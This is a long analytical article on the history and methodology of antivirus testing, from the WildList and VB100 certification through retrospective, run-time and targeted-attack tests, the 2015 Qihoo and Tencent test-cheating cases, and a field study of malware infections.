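The 128-character limit dates from 2003. A worm called Bat/Bwg.a@MM had put the EICAR string before its own code, and many products reported it as the harmless test file. Harley and colleagues note that the worm never spread among users, but it showed that an attacker could disguise malware as a well-known test file.

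Some testers still used the EICAR file to compare products. They altered a few characters or encrypted the file, then considered a scanner weak if it no longer reacted. AMTSO rejects this practice because the altered file is harmless and scanners don't need to flag it.

Spycar, a set of harmless programs that imitated the behaviour of spyware, was a more serious attempt to test without real malware. Its makers wanted to test whether a product reacted to suspicious behaviour, whatever the program looked like. Vendors then wrote ordinary signatures for the Spycar programs, so a product could pass by recognising the files even if it could not detect the behaviour. AMTSO concluded that Spycar had little practical use for evaluation.

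### Who decided what was in the wild

To certify a scanner's detection, a tester needs real malware and has to choose from an enormous number of samples. Early collections held many viruses that researchers had received but that had never infected an ordinary user, and a vendor could advertise a high detection count by adding signatures for them. Landesman (2007), in *The wild WildList*, recalls that the WildList began in 1993 to counter such marketing and identify the viruses that scanners needed to detect.

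The list relied on volunteer reporters, most of them from antivirus companies, which typically had one reporter each. A reporter from Commtouch explained the rules on Cyren's website. A sample had to be able to copy itself, and it had to come from a real customer. If two or more reporters sent in the same virus, it went on the list.

The two-reporter rule kept out errors and rumours. The preamble to the WildList Organization's *The WildList* (2011) specifies that each participant must have received a sample and positively identified it. But *The WildList* (2010) warns readers not to treat it as a list of the most common viruses, because it includes no measure of how common each one is.

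The WildList Organization also checked the actual samples and shared them with the industry as a collection called WildCore. Participating vendors therefore received the files that testers would later use on their products. According to AV-Comparatives' *The "undead" WildList*, some vendors did not receive them, so their products faced a harder test.

### How a product earned a VB100

The certificate most closely associated with the list was Virus Bulletin's VB100. In the years when it relied on the WildList, Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Procedures* set these conditions:

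- The product had to detect every sample on the WildList, both when a user requested a scan and when the computer tried to open the file.
- It could not raise a single false positive on Virus Bulletin's collection of clean files.
- It had to do this with its default settings, apart from a few adjustments to logging and the like.
- It had to detect the whole list at each of three points during the test period, with the latest updates each time.

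Virus Bulletin announced the deadline for each test about two weeks ahead and used the newest WildList available on that date. If a virus could reproduce, the engineers made new copies from the original and tested with those. When a virus changed from copy to copy, a product that recognized only the hash of the WildCore sample would have missed the new copies.

With a pass mark of 100%, a product that detects almost every sample can still be more likely to fail than to pass. Suppose a list holds 1,000 samples and a product has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of missing each. It passes with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The verdict also doesn't distinguish a product that misses a single file from one that misses half the list.

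eWeek reported on a round run on Windows Vista Service Pack 1, in which 17 of 37 products failed. McAfee's missed one sample of a virus called Virut. Trend Micro's missed a few viruses and wrongly flagged a couple of clean files. Sophos and Webroot, which shared signatures, both failed on Virut.

### What was wrong with the list

In May 2007, antivirus researchers and testers met in Reykjavik for the first International Antivirus Testing Workshop. A month later, Randy Abrams of the vendor Eset wrote in *AV industry comments on anti-malware testing* (2007) that attendees almost unanimously agreed the WildList no longer measured how well a product protected its users.

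That September, two members of the German test laboratory AV-Test published the figures behind this view. *The WildList is dead, long live the WildList!* (Marx and Dessmann, 2007) compared every edition of the list since October 1995 with overall trends in malware. AV-Test was receiving about 10,000 new malware files a month by the end of 2004, 100,000 by the end of 2006 and about 225,000 by mid-2007. From 1995 to May 2007, the WildList gained an average of 13 entries a month.

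Those two series count different things. Marx and Dessmann acknowledge that many files can belong to one malware family, so nobody should expect 225,000 entries a month, but they thought 100 to 1,000 would have been plausible. The difference in counting does less to explain why additions to the list fell from a peak average of 36 a month in 2005 to 20 in early 2007, while the number of new files rose steeply.

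Much of the difference came from the WildList's rule that malware had to copy itself. This excluded trojans, which pose as something harmless and rely on the attacker to distribute them. Marx and Dessmann cite the vendor Panda's figures for the first half of 2007, in which trojans made up 83% of newly discovered malware and worms 8%. Even a perfectly maintained WildList would have covered less than a fifth of that new malware. The list also left out adware, most exploits, everything written for systems other than DOS and Windows, and worms such as Code Red that ran only in memory.

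How much this mattered to a customer depended on how attacks arrived. Marx and Dessmann looked at Microsoft's threat rankings from July 2007. Only one of the ten threats that Microsoft's products most often stopped on desktop computers could ever have appeared on the WildList, compared with eight of the ten most active email threats. Most of those eight were old worms, which infected machines were still sending out by the thousand, and any reasonably current scanner would have blocked them. In the formula for D, s was high for a mail server and low for a desktop computer browsing the web.

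**Reporting.** The list of contributors grew much faster than the contributions. A few months from Marx and Dessmann's appendix show the pattern:

| WildList | Listed reporters | Active reporters | New entries | Most reporters for any new entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 33 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| May 2000 | 61 | 24 | 11 | 21 |
| November 2001 | 69 | 32 | 10 | 23 |
| May 2005 | 81 | 18 | 69 | 7 |
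| May 2007 | 84 | 11 | 35 | 3 |

The May 2000 peak was the LoveLetter worm, which 21 of the 24 active reporters submitted. When a worm spread worldwide in a day, almost every reporter saw it, so the two-reporter rule hardly mattered. By 2007 attackers preferred smaller, regional campaigns, such as the fake invoices that reached German inboxes every few days. No new entry that year had more than four reporters. The rule kept malware seen by only one reporter off the main list, which excluded nearly all targeted malware, however dangerous.

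Reporting was also tedious. Volunteers had to wait for a form and return it quickly, and nobody could stand in for a reporter who was ill or on holiday. Marx and Dessmann estimated that only 10–15% of the listed reporters were independent experts or users of antivirus software. They suggested that a vendor's reporter would tend to submit only samples that the vendor's own product could detect, because submitting others might lose the vendor a certificate. They called this "pure speculation" and offered no evidence that it had happened. Landesman, who also had no data, suspected almost the reverse, that reporters might neglect malware their scanners handled easily and over-report malware that competitors missed.

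By 2007 a list usually came out about 40 days after the month it covered. A virus that began to spread on 1 May 2007 was already 70 days old when it appeared in the May list, around 10 July. The July 2005 list took 86 days. Some testers then waited longer and used a list three months old. The reason given in one report was that vendors needed time to add the missing samples. By Marx and Dessmann's count, malware could be five months old before a tester first tried it on a product. By then vendors were updating their products every few hours.

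Narrow scope, thin reporting and delay all made the list a poor sample of current attacks. Sharing the samples was a separate problem that even a perfect list would not have solved, because a vendor that has the test files weeks beforehand can score highly whatever its d_new. Marx and Dessmann mostly proposed fixes for the list itself. They wanted to admit all kinds of malware, recruit more independent reporters, automate the checks and publish weekly or even daily. To address advance access, they suggested testing a product as it had stood at the end of the reporting month, before the list existed.

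At the time, Cybertrust owned both the WildList and ICSA Labs, which sold certificates, and Abrams noted that Verizon had just announced it was buying Cybertrust. Marx and Dessmann argued that an easier test lets more products pass, so the certifier sells more certificates. They wanted the list to have an independent owner, perhaps an organisation of users, so that different parties would report the malware, collect it and run the tests. Vendors had no strong reason to object to the old arrangement. At Reykjavik, Myles Jordan of Microsoft said that the industry had kept the WildList for so long because tests based on it were easy to pass. These interests help explain why known faults went unrepaired for years, but they do not show that anybody rigged a result. Virus Bulletin let each vendor enter one desktop product free of charge, so the sale of certificates cannot fully explain how the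 VB100 worked.

### What a pass still showed

John Hawes, who worked on Virus Bulletin's tests, responded to Jordan at the workshop by asking why, if the WildList was so easy, some products in every review failed to detect all of it.

Microsoft's OneCare failed in 2007, as Seltzer (2008) recalls in *The Anti-Malware Certification Problem*. About a third of the products failed a 2010 round on Vista, according to Global Security Mag's *A third of anti-malware products fail to secure Vista Business Edition*. The failures had various causes. AV-Comparatives, another test laboratory, pointed to false positives, ten-year-old viruses still on the list, and vendors that never received WildCore. Virus Bulletin's *VB100 update* (2007) traced one failure, in which CA's home product had some 20 misses, to outdated detection files that the company had submitted by mistake, partly because it was moving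 offices on the day of the deadline. Customers with automatic updates would have had better protection than the tested product provided.

Hawes (2008), in *A commitment to quality and reliability*, called the VB100 "a regular measure of the competence, reliability and credibility" of vendors. He did not claim that it measured protection against malware in general. He described the WildList as a limited subset of malware that was certain to be affecting real users. Vendors shared so many samples that nothing on the list should have been new to them, and he expected them to pass. He thought one pass or failure meant little on its own, and that readers should look for a steady record over several years.

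This defence is reasonable and compatible with almost everything Marx and Dessmann found. A vendor that passed year after year could obtain samples, analyse difficult viruses, deliver working updates and avoid flagging clean files. Some vendors could not do all of this reliably.

Landesman went further and called the list "more pertinent than ever". By 2007, criminals were selling fake scanners that reported imaginary infections and charged to remove them. A certificate that fake products could not get was useful to buyers who had no other way to identify them. Her argument supports having a minimum standard, which any test on verified malware could provide. It does not show that a certified product would protect its user well, and she gave no figures for her claim that the list had improved detection across the industry.

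Such a standard could also favour one kind of product. Paul Roberts, an analyst quoted by eWeek, said that companies that relied more on behaviour than on signatures to detect malware tended to do worse in tests like the VB100, because the tester scanned the files without running them. BitDefender had failed the Vista round and Kingsoft had passed, but Roberts did not believe BitDefender's protection was worse. If he was right, the test gave vendors a reason to spend money on signatures while signatures were becoming less useful.

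Harley and Lee report in *Call of the WildList* that by 2010 several vendors had withdrawn from tests that relied heavily on the WildList. The objections summarized in the paper include the vendors' access to the test set, the emphasis on viruses, and the long wait before a sample was listed.

### From a shared list to fresh samples

The first major repair widened the list's scope. In August 2011, the WildList Organization formally released an Extended WildList, which dropped the requirement that malware replicate, and Virus Bulletin was to use it in later VB100 tests. The Commtouch reporter welcomed the change because less than 1% of the malware his company received could copy itself. He added that the new samples were much easier to work with. They probably also made the test weaker in one respect, because a tester can make new copies of a virus but has to test a trojan with the same file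 the vendor already has.

AMTSO built a separate collection, the Real-Time Threat List. AV-Comparatives' *Certification Tests* describes it as a repository of malware samples from around the world, which AMTSO maintains and AV-Comparatives uses for certification. Virus Bulletin was slower to give up the WildList. Version 1.2 of its *VB100 Methodology* still used the full WildList and kept AMTSO's list as a backup in case a problem prevented that.

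The pass conditions changed as well. Version 1.1 of Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Methodology* ended the all-or-nothing rule and allowed a product to miss up to 0.5% of the malware and wrongly flag up to 0.01% of the clean files. Version 1.3 replaced the WildList with Virus Bulletin's own set, usually between 1,000 and 2,000 Windows programs, which the company renews frequently with malware recently seen in the wild. The new set is closer to the ideal described in AMTSO's *Sample Selection for Testing* (2018), a source of fresh, varied and widespread malware collected independently of the vendors.

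Version 1.4 of Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Methodology* introduced grades, from A+ for detecting at least 99.5% down to D for at least 75%. It also lets Virus Bulletin postpone a test if it has to show a vendor some of the samples to solve a technical problem. The test can then wait until Virus Bulletin has a set that includes files the vendor does not know. Vendors see lists of their misses and false positives only after the test and then have at least a week to dispute them.

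Version 1.7 is now in force. Virus Bulletin (2025) plans to test most products every three months in 2026, and vendors pay to take part. AMTSO's *Virus Bulletin VB100 2026 Test Series* (2026), an audit of the tests from April to June, lists 20 vendors. Some prominent vendors have left. ESET (2020) withdrew after 22 years, with more VB100 awards than any other endpoint vendor, saying it wanted its testing to reflect how security had changed.

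In Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Test Report* (2025), Varist's detection engine detected 1,841 of 1,891 malicious programs, or 97.36%, and raised three false alarms on 100,000 clean files. That earned it an A, for which the threshold is 97%. If the samples were independent draws from current malware, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.7 percentage points, so chance could have decided between an A and a B. The false-alarm figure is more reliable. According to Virus Bulletin's *VB100 FAQs*, a test with only 100 clean files would almost certainly miss a false-alarm problem, while 100,000 files can distinguish a false-alarm rate of 1% from one of 0.01%.

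The new set should measure a product's ability to detect unfamiliar malware better than the WildList did, but the score does not isolate that ability. Virus Bulletin deliberately includes threats of different ages, and a vendor may have already seen many of the files. The single detection rate therefore mixes d_old and d_new in unknown proportions. Virus Bulletin also says that it tests only the first layer of a product. It scans the files without running them, so behaviour monitoring and several other defences are not tested, and it warns readers not to assume that a product graded A protects better than one graded C.

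### The 2015 cases

A test on fresh malware can still mislead if the tested product differs from the one on users' computers. In April 2015, AV-Comparatives, AV-Test and Virus Bulletin jointly withdrew that year's certificates from Qihoo 360, a Chinese vendor. According to their statement, quoted in Graham Cluley's *Revealed*, every product Qihoo had submitted ran a detection engine licensed from Bitdefender, with Qihoo's own engine, QVM, switched off. As far as the laboratories could tell, products in Qihoo's main markets had QVM on and the Bitdefender engine off by default. The laboratories' data indicated that these default settings gave users considerably less protection and a higher risk of false positives.

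Qihoo confirmed to the laboratories that it had adjusted some settings for testing, which included sending cloud lookups to servers near the test sites. After several requests, it also confirmed the difference in engines. Publicly, however, the company denied supplying testers with a different version of its software and withdrew from all three laboratories' tests, according to South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*. Users could switch on the Bitdefender engine themselves, so the two accounts may differ partly over what counts as a different version. But the laboratories tested default settings because most people never change them.

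Qihoo also accused two Chinese rivals, Baidu and Tencent, of submitting special versions. The laboratories found differences but at first accepted the companies' explanations and concluded that neither had gained an advantage. AV-Test then noticed that Tencent's speed had improved sharply from one month to the next, according to AV-Test's chief executive, Andreas Marx, in iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests*. After further investigation, all three laboratories revoked Tencent's 2015 awards too. Qihoo and Tencent had both been among AV-Test's top six in March, according to CIO's *Tencent, Qihoo antimalware firms are accused of cheating, stripped of rankings*.

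Tencent's changes were in all recent public versions of its software, not in a special build for the laboratories, according to the laboratories' statement in Graham Cluley's *Another anti-virus vendor caught cheating in independent tests*. Hawes told The Register in *Tencent stripped of antivirus rankings for cheating on tests* (2015) that the software skipped the applications and files that AV-Test used to measure speed. Ordinary users gained almost nothing from this, and malware that used one of the exempt names could have escaped scanning.

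When AV-Test changed the applications in its speed test, Tencent's list of exemptions appeared to change with them. Hawes thought Tencent had learned of the new test through its product, because each installation sent data back to the company. A laboratory that connects a product to its vendor's servers, as cloud lookups require, may therefore disclose its test files by using them.

The laboratories promised stricter controls. Virus Bulletin's later methodology favours publicly available builds and requires the published report to disclose any significant departure from normal settings. Those rules would not have been enough to catch Qihoo, because it had also offered the Bitdefender configuration for download on apparently public pages of its website. Testers had to compare those downloads with the software used in Qihoo's main markets to find the difference.

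## Antivirus tests that stayed informative

A malware test set goes stale soon after a tester uses it. AV-Comparatives measured this after one of its September tests by sending vendors the files their products had missed. *Vendors' reaction to undetected malware samples* reports that 100 days later, many vendors had added detection for all of those files and would have scored 100% on the same set. Six others had added detection for about 90% of their misses, which would have raised their scores to between 99.2% and 99.9%. A well-known vendor outside the test series had also added about 90%, although AV-Comparatives had sent it no samples. Sharing the samples therefore explains only part of the change, because malware in circulation eventually reaches most vendors.

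To get an informative score, testers have to use attacks the vendor does not have yet, or measure something other than whether a scanner recognises a file. They have done this in several ways, all of which take more work than scanning a list of files.

### Retrospective tests

In a retrospective test, testers freeze a product at one date and run it on malware that first appears later. Nobody could have written signatures for those files before the freeze, so the score directly estimates d_new, the share of unlisted attacks that a defence stops.

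AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2016) describes the procedure:

1. Keep each product as it was on 3 March 2015 and disconnect it from the internet.
2. Collect malware that first appeared shortly after that date and spread widely, which came to 1,463 samples.
3. Scan the samples, then run any that the scan missed, to give behaviour monitoring a chance to stop them.
4. Count a sample as blocked only if the product stopped everything harmful it did. Give half a point where the product left the decision to the user.

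The laboratory tested twelve products, which scored between 47% and 99%. Half of them show the range:

| Product | Blocked | Left to the user | Missed | Score | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 1,448 | 0 | 15 | 99% | 9 |
| ESET | 1,253 | 0 | 210 | 86% | 1 |
| Emsisoft | 777 | 667 | 19 | 76% | 16 |
| Avast | 985 | 0 | 478 | 67% | 77 |
| Microsoft | 772 | 0 | 691 | 53% | 0 or 1 |
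| ThreatTrack | 682 | 0 | 781 | 47% | 50 |

Emsisoft's 76% depends heavily on the half-point rule. The product would have stopped 99% of the samples if the user had always made the right choice, and 53% if the user had always made the wrong one.

Virus Bulletin ran a test called RAP ("reactive and proactive") alongside its VB100 certificate. The original version used four sets of malware, according to Virus Bulletin's *11 out of 26 anti-virus products fail VB100 certification* (2009). Three came from the three weeks before vendors submitted their products, and measured how quickly each company dealt with new samples. The fourth came from the week after, and measured how well each product coped with files its makers had never seen.

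A later version used the ten days before the freeze and the ten days after it, and cut off the internet for the second part. Virus Bulletin combined the results in one figure:

RAP average = (2 × reactive average + proactive average) / 3

The weighting can hide a low score on the newer files, the part that matters most for new attacks. A product that scores 96% on the older files and 60% on the newer ones has a RAP average of 84%, the same as a product that scores 84% on both. This part of the test also used no clean files, so a product could raise its score by flagging files more readily and could never lower it that way. The published charts did show whether the product had raised false alarms in the certification test.

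#### The objection about cloud protection

Vendors objected that a frozen product is not the product they sell. Much of a product's protection may come from cloud lookups, and a tester cannot freeze a vendor's servers at an old date. Cutting the connection removes part of the product's defences, but leaving it on will probably let the vendor learn about the samples before the test is over.

AV-Comparatives called this objection "a marketing excuse". It argued that many companies disable the cloud connection by policy, and that cloud services mostly list known malware, so these services usually cannot classify a completely new file. In the previous year's test, some vendors' cloud services took several weeks to cover all the samples.

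That was a reasonable answer for a laptop used offline, but it is less convincing for a connected computer, because a cloud service can also use a file's rarity, which is available the first time anybody sees the file. Dependence on the cloud varies a lot between products. In AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026), Panda detected 56.1% of samples offline and 88.2% online, whereas ESET detected 96.4% and 96.7%. The laboratory had stopped collecting those samples about a month before the test, so the figures show how much each product relied on its servers, not how it would handle new malware. AV-Comparatives' *Is Microsoft Defender Enough?* attributes much of the improvement in modern protection to cloud systems. A retrospective score today would usually understate what a connected product can do, and by more for some products than for others, so even the ranking could be wrong.

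AV-Comparatives published its 2015 retrospective test report several months after the main test because its staff had to run and watch so many samples. It held the test only if enough vendors volunteered. Its *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests* lists ten retrospective tests, the first from May 2009 and the last from 2015.

### Learned detectors and the order of time

A malware classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to tell malware from clean software. Researchers with a large archive of dated files can run a retrospective test without waiting for new malware, by training a classifier on the older files and testing it on the newer ones.

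Many studies of malware classifiers used ten-fold cross-validation, a standard method in which a researcher shuffles all the examples, divides them into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, then repeats this until every part has served as the test. Shuffling lets the classifier learn from a malware family's December variants before it is tested on those from the previous January, whereas a product in use never has future variants to learn from.

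In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured how much this matters. They took 129,728 Android apps dated from January 2014 to December 2016, about 10% of them malware, and rebuilt or reran two well-known classifiers. DREBIN classifies apps by features such as those they declare or contain in their code, and MaMaDroid by the order in which they call Android system functions.

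They scored both by F1, which combines recall (R), the share of malware that the classifier flags, and precision (P), the share of flagged apps that are malware.

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With 10% malware in both training and testing, the results were:

| How the researchers divided the apps | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| All dates mixed (ten-fold cross-validation) | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
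| Malware and clean apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row matches how anyone could use a classifier. The setting that takes malware and clean apps from different periods inflates scores in a less obvious way. If the clean apps are newer than the malware, they call newer Android functions, and a classifier can score well by telling new apps from old ones.

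A classifier's F1 also depends on the share of malware in the test. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of malware and 2% of clean apps. Among 10,000 apps of which 1,000 are malware, it flags 800 malicious apps and 180 clean ones, so its precision is 82% and its F1 is 0.81. If 9,000 of the 10,000 are malware, it flags 7,200 malicious apps and 20 clean ones, so its precision is almost 100% and its F1 rises to 0.89. MaMaDroid's original paper reported an F1 of up to 0.99 on a collection in which 86% of the apps were malware. Pendlebury and colleagues put the real share for Android at around 10%, based on industry and academic estimates ranging from 6% to 18.8%.

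They therefore propose three rules for a test:

- Every training example must be older than every test example.
- The malware and the clean software in each test period must come from the same dates.
- The share of malware in the test must be close to its share in real use.

They also replace the single score with one that includes decay. They compute F1 for each month of the test period and take the area under the resulting curve:

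AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k+1)] / 2, for k from 1 to N − 1

Here f(k) is the score in month k and N is the number of months. AUT is the average monthly score, with the first and last months counting half. Over 24 months, DREBIN had an AUT of 0.58, MaMaDroid had 0.32, and a neural network that used DREBIN's features had 0.64. Ranking the three by the best scores in their original papers would have put MaMaDroid first. DREBIN beat the neural network for the first few months and fell behind later, so the better choice depends on how often the user can retrain.

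Retraining helps, but the extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) found that retrained classifiers may still perform inconsistently over time.

A test like this is easy to run once the data exist, but preparing the data took some effort. Pendlebury and colleagues estimated that extracting features from the whole archive of more than 8.5 million apps could have taken their machines three years, so they used a sample. They stopped at the end of 2016 because the antivirus verdicts they used as labels take about a year to settle for a new app. They treated an app as clean if no antivirus engine flagged it and as malicious if at least four did, and they left out the roughly 13% of apps in between. The excluded apps are probably the hardest to classify, so the true scores may be even lower.

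The test also does not measure evasion. Malware changed between 2014 and 2016 for many reasons, but its writers were presumably not trying to get past two research classifiers. The fall from 0.91 to 0.58 comes from ordinary change over time, before anyone deliberately attacks the detector.

### Run-time tests of the whole product

A run-time test, which the industry calls a dynamic test, lets malware arrive on a computer and run while every part of the antivirus product is working. AMTSO was founded in 2008, the year after the Reykjavik workshop. Its *Documents* shows that it published best practices for dynamic testing that year, guidance on testing cloud products in 2009, and guidance on testing whole products and false positives in 2010.

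AV-Comparatives' Real-World Protection Test takes malware from live web addresses, so a product can also score by blocking the page. Its Malware Protection Test covers files that arrive some other way, such as on a USB stick or a network drive. For that test's March 2026 round, AV-Comparatives gathered 10,000 recent, widespread samples, working partly from telemetry (reports from products in use). It grouped similar variants so that no single family would dominate the set, which reduces the problem that Kaur's correction for related probes addresses.

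The staff scan every sample with the product offline and again online. They then run whatever the scans did not detect, with the internet connected. If the product fails to prevent or undo all of the malware's changes within a set time, the sample counts as a miss. The results for six of the twenty products show what each stage adds:

| Product | Detected offline | Detected online | Missed after running, of 10,000 | False alarms |
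|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 92.1% | 97.8% | 3 | 2 |
| McAfee | 86.1% | 99.2% | 3 | 14 |
| ESET | 96.4% | 96.7% | 7 | 16 |
| Malwarebytes | 92.4% | 98.3% | 41 | 23 |
| Panda | 56.1% | 88.2% | 83 | 54 |
| Trend Micro | 85.6% | 93.4% | 91 | 8 |

Scanning alone would have put Malwarebytes ahead of ESET, but when the remaining files were run, ESET's product missed only 7 and Malwarebytes' missed 41. Panda's product looked far worse than Trend Micro's in the offline results, although the two missed similar numbers of files in the end.

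Protection rates across all twenty products ranged only from 99.09% to 99.98%, but the worst product missed 91 samples and the best missed 2. AV-Comparatives sensibly puts the fourteen products with 2 to 9 misses in one group, because small differences among so few misses could easily be chance. Ten of the twenty products also run on just three detection engines, from Bitdefender, Avira and Avast, so the table contains fewer than twenty independent products.

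The absolute detection rates also need some care, because they are slightly lower than they would have been on the original set. The laboratory began with slightly more than 10,000 samples and cut them to 10,000 by dropping ones that every product had detected, oldest first. This sharpened the comparison between products but made the test a little harder.

Run-time tests take much more work than scanning, because the tester has to run malware on a separate machine for each product, check what changed and restore the machine. Scanning first keeps this manageable, because only the files a product misses have to be run. The average online detection rate was 96.8%, which leaves around 320 of the 10,000 files for a typical product.

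Live web addresses are harder to test in bulk. AV-Comparatives' *Factsheet Real-World Protection Test February-March 2026* (2026) covers 200 cases and warns that a 100% score means only that a product blocked the widespread samples in that test. By the zero-failure bound, 200 clean results are compatible with a miss rate of up to 1.5%. AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test March-June 2015* (2015) had 1,895 cases, which lowers the bound to about 0.16%.

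The main weakness of these tests is the choice of malware. Widespread samples are right for estimating how well a product protects most people from most attacks, but by the time telemetry shows that a sample is widespread, many vendors already have it. The score therefore mixes d_old and d_new, as the modern VB100 score does, though these tests cover far more of the product. The score is also almost no evidence of how well a product protects against malware made for one victim.

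### Why testers score false positives as well

Publishing only detection rates rewards vendors for products that flag too much, so AV-Comparatives lowers a product's award for false alarms. In the 2026 test, a product in the best protection group got the top award with up to 10 false alarms, the second with 11 to 20, the third with 21 to 40, and the lowest with more than 40.

F-Secure and TotalAV missed the fewest samples, 2 each, but had 19 false alarms each and got the second-highest award. Microsoft missed 7 samples, had 3 false alarms and got the top award. The award cut-offs reflect a judgement about how much trouble a false alarm causes, so a reader who minds false alarms less can use the protection rates instead of the awards.

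False alarms matter more in everyday use than in a test because an antivirus product in everyday use scans far more clean files than malicious ones. If it scans 10,000 clean files for every malicious one and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean files, it raises ten false alarms for each malicious file. Users who see many false alarms tend to ignore genuine warnings.

The problem is worse for attacks that use ordinary tools. A product could stop every script-based attack by blocking all scripts, but many offices could not work without them. In its tests of targeted attacks, AV-Comparatives refuses to certify a product that blocks them all.

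### Whether testers should create malware

Testers can create malware that no vendor has. In 2006, the American magazine *Consumer Reports* tested antivirus products with about 5,500 new variants of known viruses, which a security consultancy had created for the purpose. The test angered many people in the antivirus industry.

Part of the objection was ethical, because malware written for a good reason still adds to the malware in the world, and a copy might escape. A retrospective test gets new malware without testers having to write it. Critics could also ask whether the variants were realistic. A tester who alters a virus mechanically may produce files that no attacker would send or that do not work, and a product is not wrong to ignore a broken virus.

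On the other hand, a product that misses a trivial variant in a laboratory would miss the same variant if a criminal used it. Testers who wait for real samples can also test only against malware that somebody has already caught.

AMTSO issued a document on the problems of creating samples in 2009, but its later guidance accepts the practice for targeted attacks. *Guidelines for Testing Protection Against Targeted Attacks* (2016) advises testers to design attacks for the particular network in the test, and possibly for the particular products. A tester who found an unknown flaw in popular software and kept it secret for use in tests might leave the software's users in danger, so AMTSO suggests rebuilding open-source software with known flaws added.

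In most cases, whether testers should create new malware probably depends on what makes a test realistic. Real attackers produce plenty of fresh mass-market malware, so testers have little reason to create more. But a realistic sample of a targeted attack is made for its target, so a test of protection against such attacks can't measure it using only malware already in circulation.

### Targeted attacks built by hand

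To test protection against targeted attacks, AV-Comparatives staff prepare and carry out 15 attacks by hand. In its *Advanced Threat Protection Test 2025 (Enterprise)*, each target was a fully updated Windows 11 computer with one product installed. The attacks arrived by email attachment or link, on a USB device, through a stolen account or through a trusted partner organisation. Each tried to open a stable connection back to the attacker, who could then use it to copy files or record keystrokes. The product got a point if it prevented a stable connection, regardless of the stage at which it stopped the attack.

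One attack, for example, delivered a program that was disguised as a legitimate one, contained encrypted code and had an invalid digital signature. The attack also removed the hooks that security products place in Windows to watch what programs do.

Of the six products tested, Bitdefender, CrowdStrike and ESET stopped all 15 attacks, Avast and Kaspersky stopped 13, and NetSecurity stopped 9. None blocked legitimate activity in the false-positive test. Three years earlier, nine products had scored between 8 and 14 in AV-Comparatives' *Advanced Threat Protection Test 2022 (Enterprise)* (2022), and none had a perfect score.

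With only 15 attacks, the scores are imprecise. If the attacks were independent random draws from all targeted attacks, a perfect score would still be compatible with a miss rate of up to 18%. The gap between 13 and 15 is weak evidence that one product is better, because if two equally good products missed two attacks between them, both misses would fall on the same product by chance nearly half the time. The gap between 9 and 15 is much harder to explain by chance. Certification requires a score of 8 out of 15, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 27% to 79%.

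Even these bounds are generous, because the attacks are not independent. Many use the same few toolkits, such as Metasploit and its remote-control program Meterpreter, packaged differently. Bitdefender's product stopped 13 of the 15 attacks before they ran, which suggests that it recognised something in most of them.

Five products appear in both the 2022 and the 2025 tests, and all five improved:

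| Product | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 14 | 15 |
| ESET | 14 | 15 |
| Kaspersky | 12 | 13 |
| CrowdStrike | 11 | 15 |
| Avast | 10 | 13 |

Their combined score rose from 61 to 71 out of 75. The products may have improved, but the attacks also changed, and vendors had three more years to learn what the laboratory tends to try. Participation is voluntary, and AV-Comparatives describes the vendors as confident in their products. Vendors also choose their own settings. CrowdStrike set everything to its maximum, "Extra Aggressive", so a customer with milder settings might get a different result.

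In its guidelines, AMTSO calls it "fairly unrevealing" to run one range of attacks against several products and count how many each blocks, because attackers adapt to the product they face. Suppose a company running product X is breached, and a tester shows that product Y detects every technique the attackers used. Y still might not have prevented the breach, since attackers who found Y on the company's network would have designed their attack to get past it.

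The AV-Comparatives test largely does this. In the terms used for language models, it is a fixed test with fresh attacks. The attacks are new, so no vendor can have a signature for the exact files, but every product faces the same 15, and the testers don't change an attack when a product stops it.

AMTSO suggests grading attacks on a "Zero to Neo" scale, by the skill, time and resources they require, and rating a product by how much effort it takes to defeat. A person who plays the attacker can react to what the product does, but AMTSO warns that such an exercise can end up testing the attacker's skill instead of the product. AMTSO also recommends testing on a network of computers instead of a single machine, possibly with live administrators who respond to alerts. Few testers could afford to build such a network for every product.

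AMTSO's *SE Labs Q2 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026) records a test of products from 15 vendors in which SE Labs used both threats from the public internet and targeted attacks that relied on well-established techniques.

### Protected laptops in ordinary use

All the tests described so far leave out the user, who decides which sites to visit, which files to open and which warnings to ignore. In a field trial, researchers give people computers running antivirus software and record what happens.

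*A Clinical Study of Risk Factors Related to Malware Infections* (Lalonde Lévesque, Nsiempba and colleagues, 2013) describes a field study run in Montreal between October 2011 and April 2012. The researchers recruited 50 people through posters and newspaper advertisements on a university campus and sold them identical laptops at a discount. Each laptop had Trend Micro's premium home product and a set of monitoring tools. Participants used the laptops as their own for four months and brought them in monthly to be examined. Those who came to every session got back what they had paid for the laptop, plus some extra money.

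The antivirus product detected malware on 19 of the 50 laptops, or 38%. It flagged 380 files, which came to 95 after the researchers removed repeats on the same machine. The monthly examinations turned up 20 more possible infections that the product had missed, and the researchers looked into each:

| Verdict on the suspected infection | Number |
|---|---|
| Adware | 9 |
| Other unwanted software | 7 |
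| Confirmed malware | 1 |
| Suspected malware | 1 |
| Clean | 2 |

The 18 that were not clean were on 10 laptops, so the study reports that 20% of users had an infection that the product missed. Most of the 18 were browser toolbars and similar programs that changed the home page or showed advertisements. The one confirmed piece of malware was a fake antivirus program that closed the user's other applications and asked for payment. The user called the researchers, but the program had removed itself by the time they saw the laptop.

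"20% infected" and "2% with confirmed malware" both fairly describe these results, depending on whether adware counts. Several months after the trial, Trend Micro's product still detected none of the 19 files the researchers had managed to collect. The toolbars may have gone undetected because Trend Micro chose not to classify them as malware, in which case more signatures would not have changed the result.

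The trial also had no unprotected group, so the researchers could only infer that at least 38% would have been infected without antivirus software. Some of the detections may have been false positives, as the researchers acknowledge, and some of the files might never have run.

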